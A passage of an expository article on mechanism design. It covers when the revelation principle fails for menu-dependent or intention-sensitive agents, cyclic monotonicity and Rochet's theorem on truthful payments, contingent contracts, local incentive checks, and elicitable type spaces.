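A designer can therefore try to describe a type by its choices, as Hammond does with the intrinsic type. A buyer's intrinsic type is the complete list of offers and lotteries she would accept if the seller dealt with her alone. Two buyers with identical lists have the same intrinsic type, even if one badly wants the object and the other just likes a bargain.

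Such a list is not enough to predict a first-price bid, which also depends on how the buyer expects her rival to bid. Hammond therefore adds a *modelling type*, which covers her beliefs about the others (including their beliefs about her), and a *behaviour type*, which is the strategy she picks. He drops the assumption that agents play an equilibrium and requires only that everyone maximise expected utility given their beliefs and be certain that the others do too. The direct mechanism then has to elicit the modelling type along with the intrinsic one.

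Honesty is still optimal in Hammond's setting for the same reason as in the ordinary proof, because the direct mechanism removes strategies but keeps the one the agent had picked. But preferences alone no longer determine the outcome, and the direct mechanism depends on an outside observer's beliefs about which optimal strategies the agents will pick. Intrinsic types are enough only if each type has a strategy that is optimal whatever the others' types are.

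Defining types purely by choices also excludes some rules that a direct mechanism can carry out. For example, an engineer on a flat fee may know whether the ground can carry a bridge but not care whether the town builds one. She makes the same choices among outcomes whether or not the ground is sound, so a designer who defines types by choices would see one type and have to make the same decision in both cases. Yet the rule "build if the ground is sound" is incentive compatible, since she loses nothing by telling the truth. The rule works only if her type includes what she knows and she tells the truth despite being indifferent. Hammond similarly notes that if a type has several dominant strategies, the direct mechanism and its incentive constraints depend on the rule for selecting among them.

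The designer's objective may depend on information that agents' choices don't reveal. Suppose a bridge gives resident 1 a utility of 3 and resident 2 a utility of −2, and both get 0 without it. A designer who maximises the sum of utilities builds the bridge. Doubling resident 2's utilities changes neither his choices nor any incentive constraint, but the sum falls from 1 to −1, so the designer no longer builds it.

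The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls a direct mechanism *incentive efficient* if it maximises some weighted sum of the agents' expected payoffs subject to the incentive constraints. Because any weights qualify, rescaling one agent's utility changes the weights that go with a given mechanism but not the set of incentive-efficient mechanisms. To pick one mechanism from the set, the designer has to judge how much one person's gain counts against another's. Quasilinear preferences can hide this judgment, because adding up amounts of money treats a dollar as counting the same whoever receives it.

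Efficiency can be defined from choices alone, without weights. In *Behavioral Implementation* (2012, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), de Clippel calls an outcome x efficient if the designer could give each person a set of options from which that person would pick x, with every other outcome in at least one person's set. If people have fixed rankings, this is ordinary Pareto efficiency, because an outcome that could not be in anybody's set would be one that everybody prefers to x.

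An agent's optimal report may also fail to reveal their exact type. When several types send the same message in the original mechanism, the direct mechanism gives them the same outcome whichever of their types they report. Reporting truthfully is then optimal for them, but so is reporting one another's types. In an example from Rubbini (2024), *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations*, a bidder values an object at $0, $50 or $100, and the seller will not sell below $51. A bidder with value $50 has no reason to avoid reporting $0, and the seller could just ask whether the value exceeds $50. Rubbini calls a mechanism that merges such types *quasi-direct*.

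### The option that nobody takes

The subset argument needs contraction consistency. If C(T) is the set of options that an agent would be willing to choose from menu T, the condition is

if x ∈ C(T), x ∈ S and S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(S).

Much of the literature calls it independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

Suppose a canteen offers small, medium and large portions. Type A picks medium and type B picks small. A manager who follows the construction asks diners for their type and serves medium to those who report A and small to those who report B. Neither type picked large, so no report leads to it, and the direct mechanism is a choice between small and medium.

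| Menu | Type A picks | Type B picks |
|---|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | Medium | Small |
| Small, medium | Small | Small |

Type A now gains by reporting B, so both types end up with small portions. No other direct mechanism helps, because any direct mechanism that gives medium to A and small to B offers only those two portions. The menu of three portions does produce this allocation, but a theorist relying on the revelation principle would conclude that no mechanism can.

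De Clippel describes a model of limited willpower that produces type A's behaviour, using salad, pizza and a burger as his example. Suppose diners think smaller portions are better for them but find larger ones more tempting, and A can resist at most one more tempting option. Choosing small from the full menu would mean resisting two, so she settles for medium. Without large on the menu, she has only medium to resist, so she takes small. Type B can resist two. A diner who likes to avoid extremes might make the same choices as A, because medium is a compromise only when large is available.

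Agents can also violate the condition when they are uncertain about each other and have no probabilities to work with. One rule for such cases is minimax regret. The regret from an act is its shortfall from the best payoff that the menu would have allowed, given how the uncertainty turned out, and the agent picks the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the payoffs from three messages depend on the other agent's type:

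| Message | Payoff if the other's type is low | Payoff if it is high | Largest regret with all three | Largest regret without r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| q | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| r | 0 | 8 | 6 | n/a |

The agent sends p when p, q and r are all available, but sends q when r is removed. Including r raises the best payoff against a high type from 6 to 8, which increases the largest regret from q more than the largest regret from p. If another type of the same agent sends q and no type sends r, the direct mechanism drops r, and the type that sent p now lies by reporting the type that sent q.

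Saran (2011), in *Menu-dependent preferences and revelation principle*, showed that minimax-regret preferences can fall outside the domain on which the revelation principle holds. Barlo and Dalkıran (2022), in *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*, credit him with the first demonstration that the principle fails for such agents, and work through a version of his example with two agents. In their version, all three available messages have the same largest regret, so the agent is willing to send the one the designer wants but does not strictly prefer it. Removing the unused message makes the other remaining message strictly better. The example in the table has no tie, so the failure does not require indifference.

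Contraction consistency is weaker than full rationality. Barlo and Dalkıran cite Amartya Sen's 1971 result that choices come from a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they satisfy contraction consistency and a further condition on what happens when menus grow. Consider a diner who likes larger portions but cannot notice a difference of 10 grams. She will take either portion from {100, 110} and either from {110, 120}, but only 120 from {100, 120}. Her indifference is not transitive, so no utility function represents her choices. From all three she takes 110 or 120. Removing a portion never makes her reject one she accepted before, so her choices satisfy contraction consistency and the revelation principle holds for her. If an agent chooses exactly one option from every menu, contraction consistency implies a strict ranking and is no longer weaker than full rationality.

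The construction doesn't need full contraction consistency either. It removes only options that no type picks in the equilibrium, so how agents would react to other removals doesn't matter. Saran proves that a weakened form of the condition is sufficient.

### Keeping the unchosen options

The canteen manager can repair the direct mechanism by adding a message that no type will send. Diners report A, report B or say "large", and receive medium, small or large respectively. Both types again face the full menu and report honestly.

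De Clippel proves a general version for dominant strategies, which he calls a *weak revelation principle*, for agents whose choices depend only on their own type. If some mechanism implements a social choice function f in dominant strategies, so does a mechanism in which each agent either reports a type or sends one of a set of "decoy messages". In this second mechanism, honesty is dominant and honest reports produce the outcome f prescribes.

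The designer can no longer work from a short list of inequalities, though. With consistent agents, the menu to check is the set of outcomes that f assigns as agent i's type varies and the others' types stay fixed. With menu-dependent agents, the designer has to find, for every θ₋ᵢ, some menu Xᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) that satisfies

Cᵢ(Xᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) = f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) for all θᵢ.

If f uses two of ten possible outcomes at a given θ₋ᵢ, there are 2⁸ = 256 candidate menus. Finding suitable menus is necessary but may not be enough, because honesty has to be optimal whether the other agents report types or send decoys, and a single table of outcomes has to generate every agent's menus. De Clippel thinks a tractable condition that is both necessary and sufficient cannot be found.

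Barlo and Dalkıran obtain a cleaner answer for agents who are uncertain about the others' types, because honesty then has to be optimal only when the others are honest. Each report by agent i yields an act. In the usual sense, f is incentive compatible if every type picks, from the set of these acts, the one her honest report yields. Barlo and Dalkıran call f *quasi incentive compatible* if there is a set Tᵢ, containing all these acts and possibly others, from which every type picks the act her honest report yields. Tᵢ has to be the same for all of agent i's types, since the designer does not know which type she is. They show that some mechanism has an equilibrium yielding f if and only if f is quasi incentive compatible.

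In the proof's mechanism, each agent submits a type, an act and a number. If all agents submit the act that goes with their reported type and the number 0, the designer carries out f. Otherwise the numbers determine which agent is selected, and that agent gets the act they submitted if it belongs to their set Tᵢ. An agent who deviates alone can thus obtain exactly the acts in Tᵢ. If choices satisfy contraction consistency, the designer can shrink Tᵢ to the acts that follow from reports, and the ordinary revelation principle holds again.

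The direct mechanism sometimes drops no options, but it does drop one in the main example of failure in *Ex-post Behavioral Implementation* (Barlo and Dalkıran, 2026). The paper studies equilibria in which each agent would choose the same message even after learning the others' types. In the example, Ann and Bob have to agree on coal, nuclear or solar energy. For one combination of their types, both pick nuclear from the full menu but solar when only nuclear and solar are available. This is an *attraction effect*, in which a less attractive option makes another look better. An indirect mechanism with three messages for each agent has an equilibrium in which Ann can choose among all three sources when they have these types, and she chooses nuclear. The rule to be implemented never selects coal, so the direct mechanism leaves Ann with only nuclear and solar, and she misreports her type to get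 solar.

This could not happen if f had *full range*, meaning that whatever the others' types, each agent could bring about every outcome by reporting some type. The direct mechanism would then offer each agent every outcome, so no mechanism could offer a larger menu. Barlo and Dalkıran prove, without assuming consistency, that if any mechanism implements such a rule, a direct mechanism does too. But full range is a demanding condition. The second-price auction lacks it, because no report lets buyer 1 get the object for 10 if buyer 2 bids 44.

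To study these equilibria, we also need to know how Ann chooses among acts before she knows Bob's type, and her choices among energy sources do not settle this. A natural assumption is that she picks an act from a menu if, for each of Bob's types, she would pick the act's outcome from those the menu offers for that type. Barlo and Dalkıran relay de Clippel's warning that this assumption can lead to contradictions when choices among outcomes violate contraction consistency.

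Decoys can also make new rules possible. De Clippel imagines a committee hiring one of several good candidates, each of whom has a similar but clearly weaker counterpart. Adding a candidate's weaker counterpart to the list leads some committee members to pick that candidate and has no effect on others. Suppose the designer offers member i all the good candidates plus the weaker counterpart of member j's favourite. Member i then picks j's favourite if he is susceptible to the decoy and his own favourite otherwise. The outcome therefore depends on both members' types, and de Clippel proves that dominant strategies can implement the rule. With three or more candidates and consistent members of varied tastes, Gibbard's theorem would allow only a dictatorship. Here i is still a dictator in a weak sense, since he gets any candidate whom he would pick from every list.

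### Options that other agents could have taken

An unused message can also matter to people other than the one who could have sent it. Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016), in *Mechanism Design and Intentions*, study agents who will give up money to reward kindness and punish unkindness, and who judge kindness partly by what the other person could have done instead. In a cake-division experiment they cite, people considered an offer of 20 per cent very unfair if the proposer could have offered 50 or 80 per cent, less unfair if it was the only possible offer, and less unfair still if all the alternatives were worse.

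The revelation principle fails for such agents because deleting unused messages changes how they interpret the remaining ones. Bierbrauer and Netzer use this by adding to a direct mechanism messages that would enrich the sender at the other agent's expense. When neither agent sends them, each regards the other as kind and becomes willing to forgo a gain from lying. If the designer knows how much the agents care about kindness, then under certain conditions the designer can implement every efficient social choice function, even with voluntary participation. This includes efficient trade between a buyer and a seller with private values, which Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had proved impossible in general for selfish traders.

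The result requires that no agent is selfish, because selfish agents would use the tempting messages. Bierbrauer and Netzer show that ordinary incentive compatibility is again necessary if an agent might be selfish and the rule depends only on material payoffs. A designer who does not know how much agents care about kindness can make those concerns irrelevant. If no agent can change another's expected payoff by misreporting, nobody has any kindness or unkindness to repay, and a direct mechanism that works for selfish agents works for any mixture of agents. In their setting with quasilinear payoffs, the designer can achieve this by adjusting the payments of an incentive-compatible rule without changing anyone's expected payment.

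### Agents who do not play an equilibrium

Contraction consistency concerns one agent's choices. Rubbini looks for a corresponding condition on *solution concepts*, the theories that predict how a group of people will play a mechanism. He proves that the revelation principle holds for any solution concept under which a predicted pattern of play survives each of these changes:

- deleting the messages that nobody sends (*independence of irrelevant actions*);
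- duplicating messages that several types share, so that each type has its own (*separation invariance*);
- renaming the messages, for example after the types that send them (*outcome consequentialism*).

Bayesian Nash equilibrium meets all these conditions. So does cursed equilibrium, in which agents underestimate how much others' actions depend on what they know.

Deleting messages is the step most likely to cause problems. In *level-k* models, a level-1 agent responds to an imagined naive player, a level-2 agent responds to a level-1 agent, and so on. If the theory fixes the naive player's behaviour in advance and no real agent is naive, the naive player's messages may never be sent. But everyone's reasoning still starts from those messages, so deleting them can change what everyone does. This can happen even when each agent chooses consistently, because the deletion changes what agents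 expect of each other.

Rubbini also separates the revelation principle from incentive compatibility. If agents have mistaken expectations about each other, they may report truthfully in a direct mechanism even though honesty is not the best response to honest opponents. He shows that incentive compatibility becomes necessary again if agents can work out which solution the designer is aiming for.

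Hammond's account of bounded rationality keeps the revelation principle by including each agent's simplified model of the game in her type. The model may leave out some strategies, outcomes or even other players, and the agent maximises expected utility within it. The subset argument still works inside each model, so truthful reporting remains optimal. Hammond takes these models as given, much as economists take tastes as given, but he also suggests that the way a decision is presented influences the model people use. If replacing a rising-price auction with a form that asks for a value leads a bidder to adopt a different model, she no longer has the type whose behaviour the designer copied, and the proof does not show that she will report honestly.

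## How to test whether a rule can be made truthful

When agents have fixed preferences, a designer can test a direct mechanism by treating each type's outcome as a choice. Each type gets one outcome by reporting honestly and could get any other type's outcome by lying. If the mechanism is truthful, each type has in effect chosen its own outcome from a list that includes all the others. If the designer has already settled every outcome, including payments, the test only requires comparing the outcomes on that list for each type. More often, the designer knows who should get what and needs to find out whether any payments would make everyone report honestly.

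That problem is easier to state if we separate payments from the rest of the outcome. We fix one agent and the reports of all the others, so that only this agent's type t varies. An *allocation rule* f gives type t the allocation f(t), such as the object or nothing, and p(t) is what type t pays. With quasilinear preferences, type t's utility from allocation a at price p is vₜ(a) − p. For the mechanism to be strategy-proof, the rule must pass the tests below for every combination of the other agents' reports. For Bayesian Nash equilibrium with independent types, the same tests apply, but f(t) and p(t) stand for averages over those reports.

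### From reports to price lists

Strategy-proofness restricts payments in a way that can be checked without computing any values. Holding the others' reports fixed, all of an agent's reports that lead to the same allocation must cost her the same. If one cost 5 more than another, a type whose honest report was the more expensive one would lie. The mechanism is therefore equivalent to a price list that may depend on the others' reports but not on the agent's own, and each type gets the item it likes best at the listed prices. Conversely, any mechanism that uses the others' reports to set a price list and gives the agent her favourite item at those prices is strategy-proof, because a false report can only get her a different item from the same list. The argument assumes that agents prefer to pay less, but not that their preferences are quasilinear.

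Economists call this the *taxation principle* and associate it with Hammond, Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet, who wrote *The taxation principle and multi-time Hamilton-Jacobi equations*. For example, a government could ask people how productive they are and assign each an income and a tax based on their answers. If the scheme is truthful, the government could get the same result by publishing a tax schedule and letting people decide how much to earn.

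In the second-price auction, buyer 1's price list offers either the object at buyer 2's bid or nothing at a price of zero. The direct version of the first-price auction is not strategy-proof, but it has a price list in expected terms. With values between 0 and 1, a buyer who reports r wins with probability r and pays r²/2 in expectation. One list is enough because the buyers' values are independent, so every type of buyer 1 has the same beliefs about buyer 2.

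### Comparing two types

Take two types, s and t. Neither gains by imitating the other if

vₛ(f(s)) − p(s) ≥ vₛ(f(t)) − p(t) and vₜ(f(t)) − p(t) ≥ vₜ(f(s)) − p(s).

Adding the inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

vₜ(f(t)) − vₜ(f(s)) ≥ vₛ(f(t)) − vₛ(f(s)).

Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, use the term *weak monotonicity* for the condition that switching from f(s) to f(t) is worth at least as much to type t as to type s. For the rule to be truthful, the price difference p(t) − p(s) must lie between these two values. If it were less than the switch is worth to s, s would imitate t. If it were more than the switch is worth to t, t would imitate s.

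A rule that sells the object to a buyer with value 60 but not to the same buyer with value 80 fails the test. Getting the object is worth 80 to the type that does not get it and only 60 to the type that does, so no payments can make both types report their values truthfully.

### Comparing types around a cycle

A rule can pass this test for every pair of types and still fail. Suppose an agent has three possible types, with these values for three allocations:

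| | a | b | c | Rule assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | a |
| Type 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | b |
| Type 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | c |

Moving from a to b is worth 1 to type 1 and 2 to type 2, so the pair passes, and b must cost between 1 and 2 more than a. Likewise, c must cost between 1 and 2 more than b, and a between 1 and 2 more than c. A designer could satisfy any two of these conditions but not all three, because the first two make c cost at least 2 more than a, while the third requires a to cost more than c.

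To find such failures, add the incentive constraints around a longer cycle. Number the types in the cycle from 1 to k and suppose that each considers imitating the next, with type k imitating type 1. The payments again cancel, which leaves

v₁(f(1)) + v₂(f(2)) + … + vₖ(f(k)) ≥ v₁(f(2)) + v₂(f(3)) + … + vₖ(f(1)).

An allocation rule is *cyclically monotone* if no cycle of types could raise its total value by having each type take the next one's allocation. In the example, the total would rise from 6 to 9.

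Cyclic monotonicity is necessary for truthful payments to exist, and Rochet proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that it is also sufficient. The theorem needs no assumption about the agent's values for allocations, and it holds for both finitely and infinitely many types. In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024), Rochet describes it as an extension of a result by Tyrrell Rockafellar about convex functions.

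### Finding the payments

The sufficiency argument also provides a way to calculate payments. Let ℓ(s, t) = vₛ(f(s)) − vₛ(f(t)) be the value that type s would lose by taking t's allocation, which is negative if s would gain. Type s has no reason to imitate t if

p(s) ≤ p(t) + ℓ(s, t).

If the types are towns and ℓ(s, t) is the length of a one-way road from s to t, payments can be set by choosing a type t₀ that pays nothing and charging every other type s the length p(s) of its shortest route to t₀. One route from s to t₀ goes to t and then takes the shortest route from there, so p(s) cannot exceed ℓ(s, t) + p(t), and every incentive constraint holds. Shortest routes exist unless some loop has negative length, because going round such a loop again would always shorten the route. Cyclic monotonicity means that there are no such loops.

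An example from Bikhchandani and colleagues shows the calculation at work. Let the agent be a firm that wants to license a technology, with these profits before payment:

| | No licence | Basic licence | Full licence | Rule assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | No licence |
| Type 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | Basic licence |
| Type 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | Full licence |

Every pair of types passes the test. But the basic licence has to cost at least 55 to keep type 1 from taking it, and the full licence has to cost at least 25 more than the basic one to keep type 2 from taking it. Type 3 would then have to pay at least 80 for a full licence worth 75.

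The rule becomes cyclically monotone if type 3's profit from the full licence is 85 instead of 75. If type 1 pays nothing, prices of 60 and 85 then work for types 2 and 3, because these are the lengths of their shortest routes to type 1. They are also the highest possible prices, because adding the constraints along any route gives an upper limit on what a type can pay. The shortest routes from type 1 give the lowest prices, 55 and 80. Prices between these limits work only if the full licence costs at least 25 more than the basic one.

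This room for choice disappears in an auction for a single object when values can lie anywhere in an interval. If a buyer with value 0 pays nothing, the probability of winning q determines the expected payment:

p(v) = v·q(v) − ∫₀ᵛ q(r) dr.

With two buyers whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the buyer with the higher value wins in both the first-price and the second-price auction. In both, a buyer with value v wins with probability q(v) = v and pays p(v) = v²/2 on average, so the seller earns ⅓ on average. Economists call this *revenue equivalence*.

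The buyer's utility from honesty is v²/2 too, and its slope at v is the probability of winning. Rochet explains the general pattern for types that are lists of values, with utility linear in those values. Each item on the price list gives a utility whose graph is a straight line or plane. The agent gets the highest of these utilities, so her utility is a convex function of her type, with the allocation as its slope. An allocation rule passes the test exactly when it is the slope of some convex function.

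### Afriat's theorem

Rochet noticed a resemblance between this problem and a classic one about consumers. An economist observes what someone bought at several different sets of prices and wants to know if the purchases are consistent with maximising a utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the theory. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the consumer bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly so if the other cost less. A consumer who maximises an increasing utility function can never produce a cycle of such preferences that includes a strict one. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is the only restriction. If the purchases xₜ at prices pₜ contain no such cycle, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ satisfying

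uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all observations s and t,

and a utility function that explains the purchases. Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought in observation t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar at that time.

The mechanism designer knows the utilities and the choices that types should make, and looks for prices. This resembles the economist's problem of finding utilities from known prices and choices. In both problems, ruling out cycles is enough to show that a solution exists.

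The conditions on cycles are different, though. Afriat's condition depends only on which bundle was cheaper, while cyclic monotonicity depends on sums of money. Quasilinear preferences make a dollar worth the same to every type, which corresponds to setting every λₜ to 1. Rochet's problem therefore matches exactly the problem of explaining a consumer's purchases by a quasilinear utility function, which is a stricter test than Afriat's. *Revealed cardinal preference* (Sákovics 2012) proves that the difference disappears if the value of money may vary between purchases, because the quasilinear model then explains the same data as the ordinary model with a budget.

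### Contracts that depend on the result

A mechanism designer can also let the λs vary. For example, a publisher who pays royalties makes the author's income depend on sales, which both sides can observe. Deb and Mishra (2014), in *Implementation with Contingent Contracts*, study designers who can observe the payoff an agent gets from an allocation and write it into the contract. Under a *linear contract*, an agent who reports t keeps a share λ(t) of the payoff, where 0 < λ(t) ≤ 1, and pays a fee p(t). An agent of type s who reports t therefore gets λ(t)vₛ(f(t)) − p(t). Deb and Mishra also allow any other contract under which the agent's reward rises strictly with the payoff. Without that restriction, the designer could buy the whole payoff from the agent, who would then have no reason to lie or to tell the truth.

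The test for these contracts is weaker than cyclic monotonicity. Type s *outranks* type t if s would get at least as much from t's allocation as t does, that is, if vₛ(f(t)) ≥ vₜ(f(t)). Under a truthful rule, s must then end up at least as well off as t, since s could report t and get at least t's reward. If the inequality is strict, s must end up strictly better off. A truthful rule therefore can't have a cycle of outranking with a strict link, because some type would have to be better off than itself. Deb and Mishra prove that if there are finitely many types and no such cycle, a linear contract makes the rule truthful. Any rule that a more complicated contract can make truthful can therefore be made truthful by a linear one. With infinitely many types, this equivalence can fail. In a 2016 corrigendum, Deb and Mishra repaired the proof of a lemma without changing the results.

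The licensing rule has no such cycle in its original version, where type 3 earns 75 from the full licence. Suppose a firm with the basic licence keeps all its profit and pays 56, while a firm with the full licence keeps 20 per cent of its profit and pays 14.50.

| | No licence | Basic licence | Full licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 ends up with | **0** | −1 | −0.50 |
| Type 2 ends up with | 0 | **4** | 2.50 |
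| Type 3 ends up with | 0 | −16 | **0.50** |

Each type now does best by taking the licence the rule assigns to it (in bold). With fixed prices, type 2 would have gained 10 more than type 3 from the full licence, so any price type 3 could afford would have tempted type 2. The royalty cuts that difference to 2.

No contract of this kind can make the rule with values of 2, 3 and 0 truthful. Type 1 would get 3 from type 2's allocation, while type 2 gets only 2, so type 1 would have to end up better off than type 2 to report truthfully. For the same reason, type 2 would have to end up better off than type 3, and type 3 better off than type 1. These three conditions cannot all hold.

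Contingent contracts can also implement rules that fail the pairwise test. Deb and Mishra's example is the Rawlsian rule, which chooses the allocation that gives the worst-off agent the most. Agent 1 has two possible types. The richer type gets 3 from a and 5 from b, and the poorer type gets 1 from a and 2 from b. Agent 2 gets 4 from a and 2 from b. The rule therefore chooses a for the richer type and b for the poorer. Moving from a to b is worth 2 to the richer type and 1 to the poorer, so no payments based on reports alone can make both types honest. But if anyone who reports the poorer type keeps half the payoff, the richer type gets 2.5 by lying and 3 by being honest, and the poorer type gets 1 either way.

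The model gives the principal so much power that it may not describe many real contracts. Deb and Mishra cite Jacques Crémer's argument that a seller could offer buyers a tiny share of future profits and extract almost everything. They reply that such contracts are rare, partly because a buyer with almost no stake might take the up-front payment and never make the investment that produces the profits.

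### When pairs are enough

Ten types form 45 pairs but more than a million cycles. A shortest-route algorithm can test a finite list of types without checking every cycle, but someone proving a general result about infinitely many types would much rather check pairs.

Checking pairs of types is enough when types and allocations both have a natural order and higher types always value an increase in the allocation more, a condition economists call *single crossing*. The pairwise test then only requires that higher types never get a smaller allocation. In an auction for one object, for example, a bidder's probability of winning must never fall as their value for the object rises.

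The three-type example has no such order, and its types are isolated from one another. Suppose the agent could also have a fourth type, whose values are the average of the other three types' values, which is 5/3 for each allocation. If the rule assigns a to this type, it fails the pairwise test against type 3, who gets c, because moving from a to c is worth 0 to the new type but −1 to type 3. Assigning b fails against type 1, and assigning c fails against type 2. With the fourth type included, checking pairs is enough to find the failure, which previously required checking a cycle of three.

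Whether the pairwise test is sufficient depends on the set of possible types. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a deterministic rule that passes the test can be made strategy-proof if there are finitely many allocations and the type space is rich. A rich type space contains every list of non-negative values consistent with a given partial order on the allocations. In an auction of several objects, the order might require a bundle to be worth at least as much as any smaller bundle it contains. Saks and Yu (*Weak monotonicity suffices for truthfulness on convex domains*, 2005) extend the result to any convex type space, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its types. Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (*Supplement to "Monotonicity and Implementability"*, 2010) extend it further to type spaces that become convex when their boundary points are added.

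A rule can pass every pairwise test and still be impossible to make truthful, even when the types are connected. Bikhchandani and colleagues show this by adding all the types on the three sides of the triangle formed by their original types. The types that would make the rule fail a pairwise test lie in the hole inside the triangle. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, show that the pairwise test is also sufficient on some non-convex type spaces without such holes, if the rule meets further conditions. Their main application is to buyers who treat goods as *gross substitutes*, meaning that a rise in the price of some goods never reduces demand for the others. With three or more goods, these buyers' values do not form a convex set, but the pairwise test is still sufficient for deterministic rules.

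With infinitely many allocations, the pairwise test can be insufficient even on a convex type space. Border (2019) notes in *Monotone mappings* that pairwise and cyclic monotonicity coincide in one dimension but not in two or more. For example, consider a rule that rotates the type. Let a type be a pair (x, y) of numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's values for one unit of each of two goods, and let the rule assign the quantities (−y, x), where a negative quantity means giving up some of the good. Every pair of types passes the pairwise test with equality. But take the types (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), each of which gets a value of 0 from its own allocation. If each type took the next one's allocation, and the last took the first's, the second type would get 1 and the others would still get 0. The total would rise, so the rule fails cyclic monotonicity.

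### When small lies are enough

A designer who already has payments can also save work by checking only lies close to the truth. If values are whole dollars from 0 to 100, there are 10,100 possible lies, but only 200 of them report a neighbouring value. Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, proves that local checks are enough when the type space is convex and utility is linear in the type.

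The proof starts by dividing the straight line from type u to a type w that u might imitate into steps, u₀ = u, u₁, …, uᵣ = w, short enough that neighbouring types have no reason to imitate each other. By the pairwise argument, moving from uₖ's allocation to uₖ₊₁'s is worth at least as much to uₖ₊₁ as to uₖ. The value of this move changes at a constant rate along the line, so it is worth no more to u, which lies further back, than to uₖ. Since uₖ would not pay the extra price for the move, neither would u. So u likes each type's allocation and payment at least as much as the next type's, and therefore likes its own at least as much as w's.

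The argument requires that each type has no reason to imitate its neighbours and that its neighbours have no reason to imitate it. Carroll illustrates why both directions matter with a mechanism without payments that gives an agent whichever of two outcomes she likes less. An agent with a clear preference gains nothing from a small lie, since agents with similar preferences get the same bad outcome, but a large lie gets her the outcome she wants. Checking both directions reveals the problem at indifference, where an agent with a slight preference could gain by claiming to be indifferent.

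Carroll's result also covers voting and other settings where agents report only a ranking. A voter who ranks five candidates has 119 possible lies, but only four of them swap two neighbouring candidates. If voters may hold any ranking and a voter can ever gain by lying, some voter can gain from one of these swaps. Some proposed voting rules make a profitable lie hard to compute, but Carroll points out that such rules cannot prevent manipulation altogether, because in some cases a voter could find a profitable lie by trying these swaps.

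Local checks can fail when the type space has gaps. In the three-type example, no type has close neighbours, so there is nothing to check.

### Preferences that are only partly quasilinear

Quasilinearity is a strong assumption because it means the price an agent would pay for an allocation does not depend on how much money she has left. *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) drops this assumption and uses a cyclic condition that extends Rochet's to characterise the rules that payments can make truthful.

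Some mechanisms need quasilinearity only for part of the outcomes. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms* generalise the second-price auction to any set of allocations. The designer chooses the allocation a with the highest total value and charges agent i

hᵢ − Σ vⱼ(a), summing over all agents j other than i,

where hᵢ may depend on the others' reports but not on i's. Agent i's utility is then the total value of the allocation to everyone minus hᵢ. She cannot change hᵢ, and an honest report leads the designer to maximise the rest. With two buyers and one object, setting hᵢ equal to the other buyer's value gives the second-price auction.

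*Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (Nehama, 2019) shows that honesty remains a dominant strategy if two conditions hold. First, the quasilinear function vᵢ(a) − p must match each agent's preferences whenever it gives at least one of the two options she is comparing a value of zero or more, though it may be wrong when both values are below zero. Second, hᵢ must be low enough that an honest agent's outcome never has a value below zero. The function is then accurate for every comparison between honesty and a lie, because the honest outcome always has a value of zero or more.

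Suppose a buyer values the object at 60 and has 60 in cash. She has to borrow anything beyond that, at a cost of two dollars for each dollar borrowed. Her preferences are not quasilinear, but bidding 60 in a second-price auction is still a dominant strategy, because she never pays more than 60. Now suppose the seller adds a compulsory fee of 30 and the rival bids 50. If she bids 60, she wins, pays 80 and is 40 worse off than before the auction. If she bids 0, she loses only the fee of 30. The fee makes this buyer want to lie, though it would not affect the bid of a buyer with quasilinear preferences.

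Nehama also argues that these mechanisms do not require money to be worth the same to everyone. The designer could even charge agents in different currencies, as long as each agent's payment can vary continuously. But Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, even with quasilinear preferences, payments can make a rule truthful only if it maximises a weighted sum of the agents' values plus a fixed bonus for each allocation. His theorem applies when there are at least three allocations, the rule can choose any of them, and agents may have any values for them. Nehama extends the theorem to preferences that are quasilinear only above a threshold, provided that payments never push an agent below it.

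## How much of a preference to ask for

The tests for truthful payments take the type space as given, but a designer can choose it, and often wants to know much less than an agent's whole preference. New York City's high school match lets students list only 12 schools out of hundreds, and a firm launching a product may only need to know how many customers would like it best. Asking for less saves effort and protects privacy. *Constrained preference elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2021) shows which partial questions a planner can ask while giving everyone a strict incentive to answer honestly.

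### Types as sets of rankings

Suppose an agent strictly ranks three alternatives, x, y and z. There are six possible rankings, and xyz means that the agent likes x best and z least. Here a type is a set of rankings that the planner does not need to tell apart, and a type space is a partition of the rankings into types, so each ranking belongs to exactly one type. Asking "Which is your favourite?" gives three types: {xyz, xzy}, {yxz, yzx} and {zxy, zyx}. Asking for the whole ranking gives six types, one for each ranking.

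The planner gives the agent one of the alternatives, depending on her report and possibly on a randomising device. A type space is *elicitable* if some rule for choosing the alternative makes honesty strictly better than every lie. Requiring only that honesty be at least as good as lying would be too weak, because the planner could meet that condition for any question by giving everyone the same alternative.

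The agent may have any beliefs about the device, or none that she could express as probabilities. Azrieli and colleagues therefore require that honesty be at least as good as any lie for every result of the device, and strictly better for at least one. They prove that, under this requirement, a type space is elicitable exactly when some list of menus generates it, meaning that two rankings belong to the same type if and only if they lead to the same choice from every menu on the list.

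One half of the proof is a payment rule. The agent reports a type, the planner draws one menu at random, and the agent receives what her reported type would pick from it. With the menus {x, y} and {x, z}, there are four types:

| Type | Pick from {x, y} | Pick from {x, z} |
|---|---|---|
| xyz or xzy | x | x |
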